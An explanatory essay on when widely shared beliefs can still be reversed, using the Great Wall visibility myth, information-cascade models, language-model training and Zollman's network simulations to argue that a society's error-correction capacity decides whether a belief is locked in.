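# Soft and Hard Epistemic Lock-in: When Shared Beliefs Can Still Be Reversed

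## How shared beliefs form and where AI enters

Epistemic lock-in occurs when a society settles on a shared belief and keeps holding it by default. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes it as a state in which one set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives become marginal or disappear. The lock-in is soft if a realistic disturbance, such as new evidence or organised dissent, could still undo it, and hard if none could. Much recent writing on the subject concerns large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models learn from what people write and a great many people now take answers from them. But the problem is older than computers, and a small case from China has most of its elements.

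### The Great Wall from orbit

Until late 2003, people in China widely believed that an astronaut could see the Great Wall from space with the naked eye. Xiao Chunlan, an elementary school teacher in Yunnan province, had long taught this to her pupils because it was in their textbook. According to China Daily's *China's first spaceman breaks the Great Wall fallacy* (2003), most people thought the claim came from earlier astronauts, but nobody had looked into its origin, and when some people had doubts, others dismissed them.

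The claim's origin would not have held up to scrutiny. Scientific American's *Is China's Great Wall Visible from Space?* recounts that William Stukeley, an English clergyman, wrote in a 1754 letter that the wall might be visible from the Moon, and that a *Ripley's Believe It or Not!* cartoon made a similar claim in 1932. Both claims predate human spaceflight. The textbook passage was also fiction. SpaceDaily (2004) describes a story in which a stone of the wall comes to life and an astronaut reports seeing both the wall and a Dutch sea embankment.

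In October 2003, Yang Liwei became the first Chinese astronaut to orbit the Earth. A reporter later asked him whether he could see the Great Wall from orbit, and he said no. By March 2004, the education ministry had ordered the publisher of a sixth-grade textbook to delete the line saying the wall was visible from space, according to AFP's *China rewriting textbooks after astronaut fails to see Great Wall* (2004). Tens of millions of Chinese had been assigned that book in school.

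What did it take to undo the belief? Not, apparently, fresh evidence as such, because contrary evidence existed already. Neil Armstrong, whom people had been asking about the wall ever since he came back in 1969, had made out no man-made structures from the lunar surface. Jeffrey Hoffman flew five space shuttle missions between 1985 and 1996, with many passes over China, and never saw it from low orbit. Even a pencil would have gone some way. Wang Yusheng, curator of the China Technology Museum, estimated that a wall averaging ten metres across vanishes from human sight at about 36 kilometres, roughly a tenth of the height at which a spacecraft usually orbits. (The estimate is a rough one. Hoffman could pick out roads and irrigation ditches, because they stood out from the land around them, and the wall mostly does not.)

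Yang's answer differed from the earlier ones mainly because China's own first astronaut gave it to the press at home, where a ministry with authority over the textbook heard it and acted. The reversal was incomplete. Two American astronauts, Eugene Cernan and Ed Lu, have said they saw the wall from low orbit, and NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005) says only that the wall generally isn't visible from there to the unaided eye. Wei Chengjie, a remote-sensing professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was still calling for more tests and better astronaut training some years later.

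### Independent and copied agreement

Xiao Chunlan had acted reasonably. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that no one has the time or means to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other people who know more. This dependence becomes a problem when people treat the number of people who agree with a claim as a measure of the evidence for it.

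How much evidence agreement provides depends on whether people reached their answers independently. Suppose four people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right seven times out of ten, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If each person investigates independently and all four answer yes, the odds that yes is correct are 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3, or about 30 to 1, and a listener may be 97 per cent confident. If one person investigates and answers yes, and the other three repeat her answer, the odds are only 7 to 3, and the listener should be 70 per cent confident. The listener hears four people say yes in both cases. Most real agreement lies between these extremes, since people who repeat a claim often check it a little first, and people who investigate separately may share a teacher or a faulty instrument.

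Agreement can spread by copying even when nobody is careless. Suppose someone privately leans towards no but has heard two others say yes. She may sensibly decide that two opinions outweigh one, and say yes too. The next person hears three yeses and never learns of her doubt, which was the only new evidence she had. Economists call this an information cascade. Qiu and colleagues draw on that work, in which people who go by what others do rather than what they themselves know can end up overconfident or wrong.

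Readers are poor at telling copied agreement from independent agreement, at least in an experiment with written articles. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), 240 adults in the United States read invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four articles that predicted improvement and one that predicted the opposite, each citing a different expert. A second group read the same mix, but the four hopeful articles all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would continue to improve. Compared with the third group, ratings were 15 points higher in the first group and 13 points higher in the second, and the 2-point difference was not statistically significant. The pattern held even among participants who could pick every cited expert, and no one else,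 from a list, so a failure to notice the repetition doesn't explain it.

These readers' judgement is defensible, because four journalists who all turn to one expert may have vetted her, in which case their agreement carries some information. The researchers therefore replaced the journalists with students writing about a proposed Swedish tax, who plainly lacked the expertise to verify anything. They also put the same six facts into every favourable essay, so that four essays held no more information than one. Separate sources now added 12 points and a single source 11. A further experiment used the Japanese articles again and asked participants to identify the sources before giving their rating, which barely helped (14 points against 11). The illusion persisted even in people who had just stated that independent sources deserve more belief. People did discount mere repetition when the claim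 concerned something a witness perceives directly, such as an event.

With about 80 people in each group, these experiments could have missed a small tendency to discount copied claims, and readers with no stake in Swedish taxes may think less carefully than voters considering their own. Still, a gap of one to three points is very small for a comparison between four sources and one. Outside the laboratory, Yousif and colleagues cite a study of blogs that deny climate change. More than 80 per cent of them relied on the same source, so someone who read several would have seen what looked like independent agreement.

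### How a language model learns

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers build the model in stages, beginning with pre-training, for which they gather an enormous body of text. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), this text usually includes a large part of the public web, much of it from the nonprofit archive Common Crawl, along with books, academic papers, computer code and Wikipedia. Few developers publish the whole collection, but researchers released one, called Dolma, in full. Common Crawl supplies 85.3 per cent of its three trillion tokens.

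In pre-training, a model learns to predict this text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the prediction is poor, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. Over trillions of tokens, the model's predictions come to match the habits of the people who wrote the text.

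What such a model learns about the Great Wall thus depends on how people have written about it. The model is trained to predict the next token, regardless of who wrote the text or what grounds they had for it. A page by someone who checked the claim counts as much as a page by someone who copied it, unless the developers filter or weight them differently. According to Barolo, patterns that are common in the training text generally become common in the output, and rare ones stay rare. The training text also has a cutoff date. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was not trained directly on anything later than September 2024.

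At this point the model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, notes that early models of this kind had no explicit way of following instructions. Developers therefore train the model further, first on examples of instructions with suitable responses and then on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to predict which answer people would favour, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a method developers have added more recently, which doesn't need this prediction. For questions with a known answer, a fixed rule compares the model's output with that reference answer. This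 works well for arithmetic but is less useful when people disagree about what the reference answer should be.

People therefore influence a model in two ways, by writing the text it is trained on and by judging its answers. A judge who believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from orbit may well prefer an answer that agrees with him. If an earlier model has already influenced the writing and judgements that developers use to train the next one, the result is a feedback loop between models and their users.

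### Answer engines

People used to look things up online by typing a few words into a search engine and choosing among the pages it listed. An answer engine is an AI system that answers the question directly instead of sending the reader to sources. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and the AI summaries that search companies now place above their links. Some answers come from the trained weights alone. For others, the system first fetches web pages and writes a reply from them, often with links. Either way, the user reads a single text and has to take an extra step to find out how many separate sources lie behind it. In the experiments on Japan's economy, by contrast, participants saw each expert's name in blue underlined type.

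Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Using them for news is newer and much less common. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent of respondents in a year, and only 1 per cent called AI their main source of news. The report is part of an annual survey that the University of Oxford says covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. For news, the survey suggests that most users still add chatbots to their other sources, although Marchal and colleagues at Google write that language models often supplant traditional search.

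How often people go on from an AI answer to its source is less clear. In a Reuters Institute survey, 4 per cent of respondents said they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the original news source, against 19 per cent from search. But only 9 per cent of people in the 27 markets surveyed use chatbots for news at all, so the 4 per cent amounts to nearly half of those users. These figures are also self-reported and may overstate how often people click through. A more direct measure of checking is that about a third of people who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot itself whether a news source is reliable.

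### Steady states and the way back

Four terms from the study of systems that change over time help describe whether a shared belief can be reversed. All four can be illustrated with a marble on a tray that has two shallow dips separated by a low ridge and, near the rim, a deep hole with steep sides.

The marble comes to rest at the bottom of the left-hand dip. This is a *steady state*, a condition that a system stays in unless something disturbs it. If you tap the tray lightly, the marble climbs the side a little and rolls back. A steady state's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a system moves to that state. Here, it is all the spots from which the marble would roll to the bottom of the left-hand dip. A push changes where the marble settles only if it carries the marble over the ridge, even if only just.

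If someone slowly tilts the tray to the right, the marble stays in its dip until, at some angle, it rolls over the ridge into the other one. Levelling the tray removes the cause of the move but doesn't bring the marble back. To return it, someone has to tilt the tray to the left, well past level. This is *hysteresis*, a system's dependence on its past, which means that undoing a change takes more than removing its cause.

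The hole is an *absorbing state*, one that a process cannot leave on its own. A marble that drops in will not roll out, though someone could still lift it out. The term describes only the tray and the marble, so it leaves open whether anyone is there to do that.

The belief about the Great Wall was stable, like the marble in a dip. Pupils learned it, some of them presumably became teachers and passed it on, and an occasional doubter wasn't enough to dislodge it. It also showed some hysteresis, since withdrawing the 1932 cartoon would have changed nothing once the claim was in the schoolbooks. Yang Liwei's answer, backed by the ministry's order, was enough to change it.

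The tray in this picture keeps its shape, but a society's beliefs can change the conditions that sustain them. They affect what schools print, what researchers think worth examining, and now also what text the next language model learns from. A belief may become harder to reverse while people hold it, or fewer people may remain who could challenge it. In 2003 the belief could still be reversed because someone could go and look, a reporter asked him, the public heard the answer, and a ministry corrected the book. For a society that takes more of its beliefs from AI systems, the question is which changes would remove that means of correction.

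## What separates reversible convergence from permanent lock-in

In 2002, the belief about the Great Wall was widespread and stable, just as a permanent belief would be. Nobody could have told from the belief alone that it would be gone from the textbook two years later. A definition of lock-in must therefore require more than persistence to separate reversible beliefs from permanent ones, and existing definitions differ on what else is required.

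### What the published definitions count

Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean both the lasting dominance of one set of ideas and, in their mathematical model, the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. (In formal belief-revision theory, "epistemic entrenchment" instead means a ranking of one reasoner's beliefs by how reluctant she would be to give each up.) Their example of a false belief on which a population may converge is geocentrism, the doctrine that the Sun circles the Earth, which was dominant for a very long time but was eventually abandoned. Time in the model never ends, so "irreversible" can mean that the group never reaches the truth. They also mention counteracting forces, such as human fact-checking, but leave open how these would interact with the feedback loop. The model therefore describes an absorbing state, which the group cannot leave under the model's rules, but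 does not show whether outside intervention could end it.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman instead define lock-in by what an observer could predict. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.) A feature of the future is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less so afterwards. They mean uncertain to an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still can't foresee the weather or the DNA of people not yet born.

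This definition usefully excludes outcomes that were bound to happen. If every civilisation with good telescopes comes to believe that planets orbit their star, the observer never had much doubt about it, so nothing became locked in when the astronomers agreed. But the definition suits very long futures better than schoolbooks. Its examples include human extinction, the lock-in of values that most concerns its authors lasts at least millions of years, and nobody can consult the observer about a sixth-grade reading book.

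Forethought considered and rejected the philosopher Toby Ord's description of lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. That description requires somebody to specify who might make the change and what options they have, which is awkward if, for example, the only party able to make it is an AI system designed to dislike the change. Defining lock-in by prediction avoids this problem, but Forethought concedes that such a definition can't distinguish a society that rashly fixes its current best guess from one that has thought hard, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind. For shared beliefs, that drawback seems too serious to accept, because the difference between those two societies is much of what one wants to know.

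How long a belief has lasted doesn't by itself show how hard it would be to change. The simplest definition of lock-in would count anything that stays the same, within some margin, for a long time. Researchers could measure that, but only after that time had passed. The definition would also count a wall along with people's beliefs about it, and it would treat a belief that has survived a hundred challenges the same as one that nobody ever challenged.

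### A working definition with three settings

This report's use of "soft" and "hard" does not come from any of these authors. The working definition applies to a shared belief that persists by default. It requires specifying a period, a list of disturbances, and, following Ord's question about who could make the change, the people who could bring those disturbances about without sacrificing more than they could bear. The lock-in is hard if none of those disturbances would undo the belief within the period, and soft if at least one would. A disturbance undoes the belief if it leads enough people to give the belief up that it does not return once the disturbance has passed.

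In 1995, the belief that the Great Wall is visible from space was a hard lock-in over a single school year if only one class in Yunnan might act on it. A pupil who worked out the limits of human eyesight could perhaps have persuaded her classmates, but the textbook would not have changed. The same belief was a soft lock-in over ten years if a space programme and an education ministry were among those who might act.

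Calling a belief permanent is therefore meaningful only once all three settings are fixed. If every physically possible disturbance counts, however much effort it takes, then hardly any belief is hard, since a sufficiently thorough invasion can end a belief by killing everyone who holds it. Counting only small disturbances that take almost no effort, and only for a week, would make almost every settled belief hard.

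*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) gives a more exact definition, but for the character of a single AI model. It lists the disturbances that the model's behaviour should withstand, including reworded prompts, role swaps and mild attempts to get round its rules. Under this definition, reversing lock-in means making a large change to the model's weights or losing some of its ability. Societies have no standard tests of that kind, so the criteria, including the time period, remain a matter of judgement. Two people who agree on the facts may disagree about whether a belief is locked in because one considers a decade and the other a century.

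### How two early choices can decide for everyone

The clearest case of soft lock-in is the information cascade, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch analysed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Suppose farmers decide one after another whether to plant a new seed, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer runs a private trial that correctly identifies the better seed seven times in ten. Each sees what the earlier farmers planted, but not their trial results.

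Ann goes first and follows her trial. Suppose it favours the new seed, so she plants it. Bob can infer her result from her choice. If his own trial agrees, he plants it too. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees that two people have planted. Ann's result must have been favourable, which puts the odds that the seed is better at 7 to 3. Carol learns less from Bob, who may have tossed a coin. He would plant with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85 if the seed is better, and 0.3 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.65 if it is worse. His choice therefore multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31, which brings them to about 3.05 to 1. Even if Carol's own trial comes out against the seed, multiplying by 3/7 leaves the odds at about 1.31 to 1 in favour, so she plants whatever her trial showed.

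Dan can work this out, so Carol's choice gives him no information. He faces the same odds she did, so he plants too, as does everyone after him. A million farmers may end up planting the seed based only on Ann's trial and whatever they can infer from Bob.

With these numbers, a cascade begins right after the second farmer 79 per cent of the time, and only about one valley in 2,500 gets past the tenth farmer without one. If a trial is right with probability *p*, the cascade is the correct one with probability *p*(*p* + 1) / (2 − 2*p* + 2*p*²). For *p* = 0.7, that is 75 per cent. A farmer who ignored her neighbours would be right 70 per cent of the time, so watching the whole valley improves her chance of being right by about five percentage points. Together, the farmers have more than enough evidence. If they could see one another's trial results instead of one another's fields, they would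 eventually settle on the right choice, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021).

### Why a little public information is enough

Suppose an agricultural institute runs one trial, no more accurate than a farmer's, and publishes an unfavourable result. The odds fall from 3.05 to 1.31. The next farmer still leans towards planting, but if her private trial was also unfavourable, her odds fall to 0.56 to 1 and she declines. Her choice depends on her own evidence again, so the people after her can learn from it. Even a less accurate institute trial, right 57 times in 100, would be enough. The number of farmers who have already planted doesn't matter, because only the first two added any evidence.

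A single public report breaks the cascade but doesn't guarantee that the correct one will replace it, so a steady supply of reports matters more. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, when private evidence is right three times in four and there are no public reports, the thousandth person finds the correct cascade in progress 81 per cent of the time. An average of one report per thousand people raises that to 86 per cent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 per cent.

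Other kinds of conformity are harder to reverse. People may go along because others would punish them if they didn't, because a product is worth more when many people use it, or because they like to fit in. In these cases, each person who joins makes the behaviour more stable. The economist Brian Arthur used "lock-in" for technologies that become inflexible in this way, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) extends his idea to self-reinforcing norms that arise when people work with AI. A belief that began as a cascade can later be reinforced in these ways too, for instance when an examination rewards it.

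The cascade also requires a limit on how strong anyone's private evidence can be. According to *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017), wrong cascades do not form if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, because someone eventually has strong enough evidence to ignore the crowd.

### What people and AI agents do in experiments

Real people are harder to dislodge than the farmers in the model. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010), in *Fragility of information cascades*, had participants guess in turn which of two states a random draw had selected. Each saw the earlier guesses and a private clue that was right two times in three. A second group watched those guesses but had better clues, right four times in five. Someone in that group whose clue contradicts a cascade should always follow the clue. Only a third of the cascades broke in this situation, and only 15 per cent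 did once participants had seen five or more identical guesses. Participants also reported more confidence with each further guess, although in theory the later guesses carry no information. Similarly, readers in the study by Yousif and colleagues gave almost full weight to four articles quoting one expert.

Yet Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, ran much longer sequences and found that cascades were short-lived. They formed, collapsed and formed again, and when a new cascade reversed the old one, it usually switched to the correct answer. The two results are compatible, because whether a cascade looks permanent depends on how long it is observed. If each new guess has a one-in-twenty chance of ending a cascade, the cascade will usually last through the first few guesses, but it has a 64 per cent chance of ending within twenty.

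AI agents can also follow earlier choices. In the Music Lab experiment, people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets that showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared the original data with populations of AI agents that saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. The paper measured a song's appeal by its popularity among participants who chose without seeing counts. In 15 of 16 human markets, later choices matched the songs' appeal better than earlier ones did. Across 13 language models, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero when the list ranked songs by popularity.

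That is evidence that the agents had a weaker tendency to correct than people did, but the comparison is loose. The agents read lyrics, whereas the people had listened to music. Every agent population also consisted of copies of one model, and might have corrected given a longer run. Models that scored higher on a general capability index drifted less from their independent judgement, so newer models may herd less too. However, Hashemi and colleagues found that lower susceptibility did not ensure self-correction.

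### Hard cases

The following examples test the definition on difficult cases. They assume a period of thirty years and three disturbances: new evidence, organised dissent and a change of leadership. Anyone in the society may act, using no more resources than a university or a newspaper could spare.

Nearly everyone with some schooling believes that the Earth goes round the Sun, and nothing likely to happen in thirty years will change that. Taken literally, the definition makes this hard lock-in, which seems wrong. The problem is the word "likely". Strong evidence against the belief is unlikely because the belief is true, but people who hold a false belief don't expect strong evidence against it either. So the list of disturbances has to include the evidence that would turn up if the belief were false, whether or not anyone expects it. Astronomers who found such evidence could publish it,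 and others could repeat the observation. With this change to the definition, the belief counts as soft lock-in, and its persistence is no cause for concern.

A society can still be able to drop a false belief after it has lost the evidence needed to replace it with the true one. Suppose the last copy of a book burns, and what people know of it comes from a hostile summary. Scholars may come to distrust the summary, so the belief that it is accurate remains soft. But they can't recover what the book argued unless a forgotten copy exists. Forethought gives the milder example of the Bible, whose writers didn't record enough for anyone to determine what they would have thought about moral problems that new technology has since created.

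When a state enforces a doctrine, whether it can be reversed depends almost entirely on who may act. A private citizen faces something close to hard lock-in, while the ruler could drop the doctrine at any time. History suggests that thirty years is a long time for such enforcement to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Forethought cites, argues that leadership succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, and that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. A doctrine would therefore be harder to reverse if its ruler never died and there were no other societies to compare with.

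A false belief may last indefinitely if nobody has reason to check it. The lock-in is still soft if a check would be easy and would settle the question. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker in which participants had to pay a small fee for a private clue. In theory, only the first person should buy one and everyone else should imitate her, so the group relies on a single clue forever even though each person acts sensibly. The actual participants bought more clues than that, so a little unprofitable curiosity seems to be normal, but it would be unwise to rely on it when the check is dull and the answer looks settled.

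Sometimes people could reverse a belief but never do. This is not lock-in by Ord's standard, but it may well be by Forethought's, since a good observer would have predicted that the belief would last. Under the working definition, the belief is soft if a disturbance on the list would reverse the belief if it happened. That condition can fail even when nobody forbids anything. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), an essay on how people treat AI systems' reports about their inner states, describes an "epistemic immune system". Its signs are that people raise new objections whenever someone answers the old ones, and never say in advance what would change their minds. High standards of evidence alone do not amount to one. If a society would respond this way to any evidence, then no evidence would reverse the belief, and it is soft only if dissent or new leadership would work.

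### Consensus, polarisation and stagnation

Consensus means that people agree now. It doesn't show how they would respond to a challenge, so it can be soft, hard or about to collapse.

A claim of lock-in has to name the group it applies to. A society polarised into two camps with opposite beliefs has not converged as a whole, but each camp may still be locked in. Qiu and colleagues make the related point that tuning language models to individual users would only replace one echo chamber for everybody with a small one for each person.

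Stagnation is a general failure to learn. A society can hold one belief fixed while making rapid progress on everything else, and opinions can change a good deal without anybody learning much. Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey illustrates the second case with a cascade that has lasted for a hundred people. Suppose there is then a 10 per cent chance that the better option is redrawn at random, and so a 5 per cent chance that it changes. That possibility is enough to make the next person rely on her own evidence again. The chance that the crowd ends up reversing its choice is more than 9 per cent, nearly twice the chance that the better option has changed.

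## Error correction as the test of reversibility

People gave up the belief that the Great Wall is visible from space because someone could check it and others acted on what he found. One way to judge whether a shared belief is reversible is therefore to examine the society that holds it. On this test, a belief is reversible to the extent that the society has error-correction capacity, meaning that people can still find out that they are wrong and act on what they learn.

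The test is practical because anyone can ask today whether a country has laboratories that check one another's work, newspapers that print corrections, and ministries that read them.

### Five parts

A correction starts with independent evidence, which comes from neither the belief itself nor people repeating it. Yang Liwei provided such evidence when he reported that he could not see the Great Wall from orbit. A fourth article quoting the same economist adds no independent evidence. If people investigate and write less because an AI system gives them the answer, a society has less of this evidence.

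Correcting a shared error also requires someone to have a reason to check for it. The person who checks bears the burden while everyone benefits from the result, so people are tempted to leave checking to others. Better communication can increase this temptation. Manso and Pourbabaee (2022), in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge*, model people who can try new ideas or watch others try them. In their model, more connections help a discovery spread but may lead to fewer discoveries, and under some conditions people end up more alike and worse off.

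Criticism then needs a channel to spread through. Jeffrey Hoffman did not see the Great Wall on any of his five shuttle flights, but this made no difference to pupils in Yunnan. Even where a channel exists, errors may spread further than corrections. Kevin Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which only people who have already picked up a false claim take up its retraction and pass it on. Fewer people can therefore spread the retraction than could spread the claim.

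Enough of the people who hear an objection must be able to tell whether it is a good one, or at least know whose judgement to rely on, though they needn't be experts themselves. Readers who give one expert quoted four times nearly as much weight as four different experts are not well placed to judge. For a technical belief, the people who need this ability may be a few thousand specialists.

Finally, institutions have to act. A mistake stays in a schoolbook until the publisher corrects it, and a doctor who has changed her mind may still need a regulator to approve the new treatment.

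### When one part is missing

The history of stomach ulcer treatment shows how error correction can fail when part of the process is missing. For much of the twentieth century, doctors treated ulcers mainly by reducing stomach acid. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered that the major cause was a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and they later won a Nobel Prize for it. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, had been treating ulcer patients with antibiotics since 1958, reportedly with great success. He had evidence and good reason to pursue it, but he lacked a channel for sharing it and an institution willing to act on it. He couldn't get his results published, the Greek authorities eventually fined him, and his work didn't change how ulcers were treated outside his own practice.

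The acid theory also had support, which made it harder for doctors to judge the alternative. According to Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, treatments that neutralised or suppressed acid healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, against about 30 per cent for a placebo. Ulcers tended to return when patients stopped treatment, but a doctor could easily take that as a reason to continue it.

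One missing part is enough to block correction, but a part that works only rarely may not be. Suppose that each of the five parts has an 80 per cent chance of working in any given year, independently of the others, and that a correction needs all five in the same year. The chance of a correction is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent a year, and the error is almost certain to be corrected within thirty years. If one part works only 10 per cent of the time, the yearly chance falls to about 4 per cent, but the chance of a correction within thirty years is still 71 per cent. If that part works 1 per cent of the time, the thirty-year chance is 12 per cent, and if it never works, the chance is zero.

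On these assumptions, weakening one part mostly causes delay, and the lock-in becomes hard only when a part has almost gone and nothing can replace it. There is often a substitute. A foreign newspaper may print what the domestic press won't, and a striking demonstration may persuade people who can't follow the statistics. When Marshall couldn't convince his colleagues, for example, he drank a solution of the bacteria and fell ill.

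The least realistic assumption is that the parts work independently. Manso and Pourbabaee's model suggests that a better channel can leave fewer people with a reason to look.

### What criticism has to do

Philosophers discussed most of these parts long before anyone modelled them. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives several reasons for not silencing an opinion. It may be true, and whoever suppresses it assumes he can't be wrong. It may be partly true and supply what the accepted view lacks. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it come to hold the true belief as a prejudice, without knowing its grounds and eventually without grasping its meaning.

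Mill also argues that our right to be confident in our best-supported beliefs rests on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". His example is the Roman Catholic Church. He considered it the most intolerant of churches, yet even it heard everything that could be said against a candidate before making him a saint. Mill thought experience alone was not enough to correct errors, because people have to discuss what it means. He did not think that truth reliably defeats persecution, only that people will generally rediscover it over the ages, until it reappears at a time when it can survive. Because this can take centuries, it offers some reassurance about the very long run but little about a period as short as thirty years.

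Inviting people to correct a shared belief achieves little if nobody wants to. In an 1898 lecture, the American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce argued that to learn, one must want to learn and must not be satisfied with what one is already inclined to think. From this he drew the rule "Do not block the way of inquiry" and listed common ways of breaking it: asserting something with absolute certainty, declaring that nobody can ever know the answer, calling something basic and therefore inexplicable, and announcing that a law has reached its final and perfect form. None of these requires a censor, so a society with a free press and full libraries could still break Peirce's rule if everyone regarded the matter as closed.

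Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, set out four conditions that a scientific community must meet for its criticism to be effective. It needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members must share public standards to which critics can appeal. They must treat one another as intellectual equals, allowing for differences in expertise, so that a view doesn't prevail because its supporters have more money or power. Finally, there must be uptake, meaning that the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism. A forum where anyone may object but nobody ever answers provides a place for criticism without uptake. Longino was explaining how science can be objective, so applying her conditions to a whole society extends her account.

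Karl Popper took the same concern into politics. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he proposed replacing the old question of who should rule with the question of how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. For him, the important difference between governments was whether people could remove them without bloodshed. His approach requires less of the public than Mill's, because voters needn't know which policy is best or agree on what went wrong, as long as they can remove a government whose policies they find intolerable.

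Mill and Longino both suggest that criticism works better the more freely it circulates. Zollman's models describe a case where that isn't so.

### How careful researchers can abandon the better method

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers who can use an established treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be better or worse. They initially give the new treatment a 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent chance of being better. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one.

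Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials happen to go slightly against it. Each such result has a 40 per cent chance if the new treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse, so each multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 2/3. When the researchers share their results, everyone's odds fall to 4/9 of what they were. The most hopeful researcher began at 66 per cent, or odds of about 1.94 to 1. Her odds are now 0.86 to 1, or 46 per cent. The other researchers' probabilities fall to 32, 30 and 18 per cent.

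Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody uses it. Further work with the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so the group has permanently lost the better treatment. When the new treatment is better, both trials go against it 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

All four reasoned correctly from everything they knew. But if the most hopeful researcher hadn't heard about her colleague's result, she would have stood at 56 per cent and run another trial. That trial would have had a 60 per cent chance of going well, and a good result would have brought her back to 66 per cent. The farmers in an information cascade go wrong because they can't see one another's trial results, whereas these researchers see every result but stop running trials.

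Zollman then simulated larger groups. Researchers begin with random opinions. In each round, they use the method they prefer, then update their beliefs by the rules of probability, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. A run ends when everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new method is better, or when everyone uses the old one. The second outcome is an absorbing state, because the group no longer produces evidence about the new method.

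He compared three arrangements, running each 10,000 times. In a *complete network*, everyone sees everyone's results. In a *cycle*, the researchers form a ring and each sees only the results of her two neighbours. A *wheel* is a cycle with one member who is connected to everybody. The cycle found the better method most often and the complete network least often, while for speed the order was the reverse. Zollman also tested every possible network of six people. Their success rates lay between about 80 and 90 per cent, and the networks with fewer connections generally did better. (He warns against taking the absolute rates too seriously, since they depend on how different the two methods are.)

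The sparser network has the advantage because it limits the spread of results that are misleading by chance. In a complete network, a run of these results reaches everyone at once. When some researchers don't see them, they keep using the new method and later have results to share with the others. When only one of six researchers was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have no one using it in the next round.

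Stubbornness can have the same effect. In 2010, Zollman extended the model so that researchers were uncertain about both methods, and varied how firmly they held their first opinions. Suppose a method succeeds in 8 of 12 new trials. A researcher whose existing opinion is as strong as if she had seen 2 successes in 4 trials raises her estimate of the method's success rate from 50 to 62.5 per cent. If her opinion is as strong as if she had seen 200 successes in 400 trials, she raises it only to 50.5 per cent, so she will be slow to abandon a method.

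With very stubborn researchers, the complete network did best, because nobody gave up too early and everyone eventually received enough evidence to be persuaded. Stubborn researchers in a sparse network did badly, because many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community benefits from *transient diversity*, disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise point out that whatever keeps researchers' views diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

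### Where the effect disappears

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that less communication helps only when the question is hard. In Zollman's 2007 simulations, the old method succeeds 500 times in 1,000 on average and the new one 501 times. This difference is so small that a batch of 1,000 trials points to the wrong method nearly half the time. If the new method succeeded 525 times in 1,000, a batch would do so only about one time in twenty.

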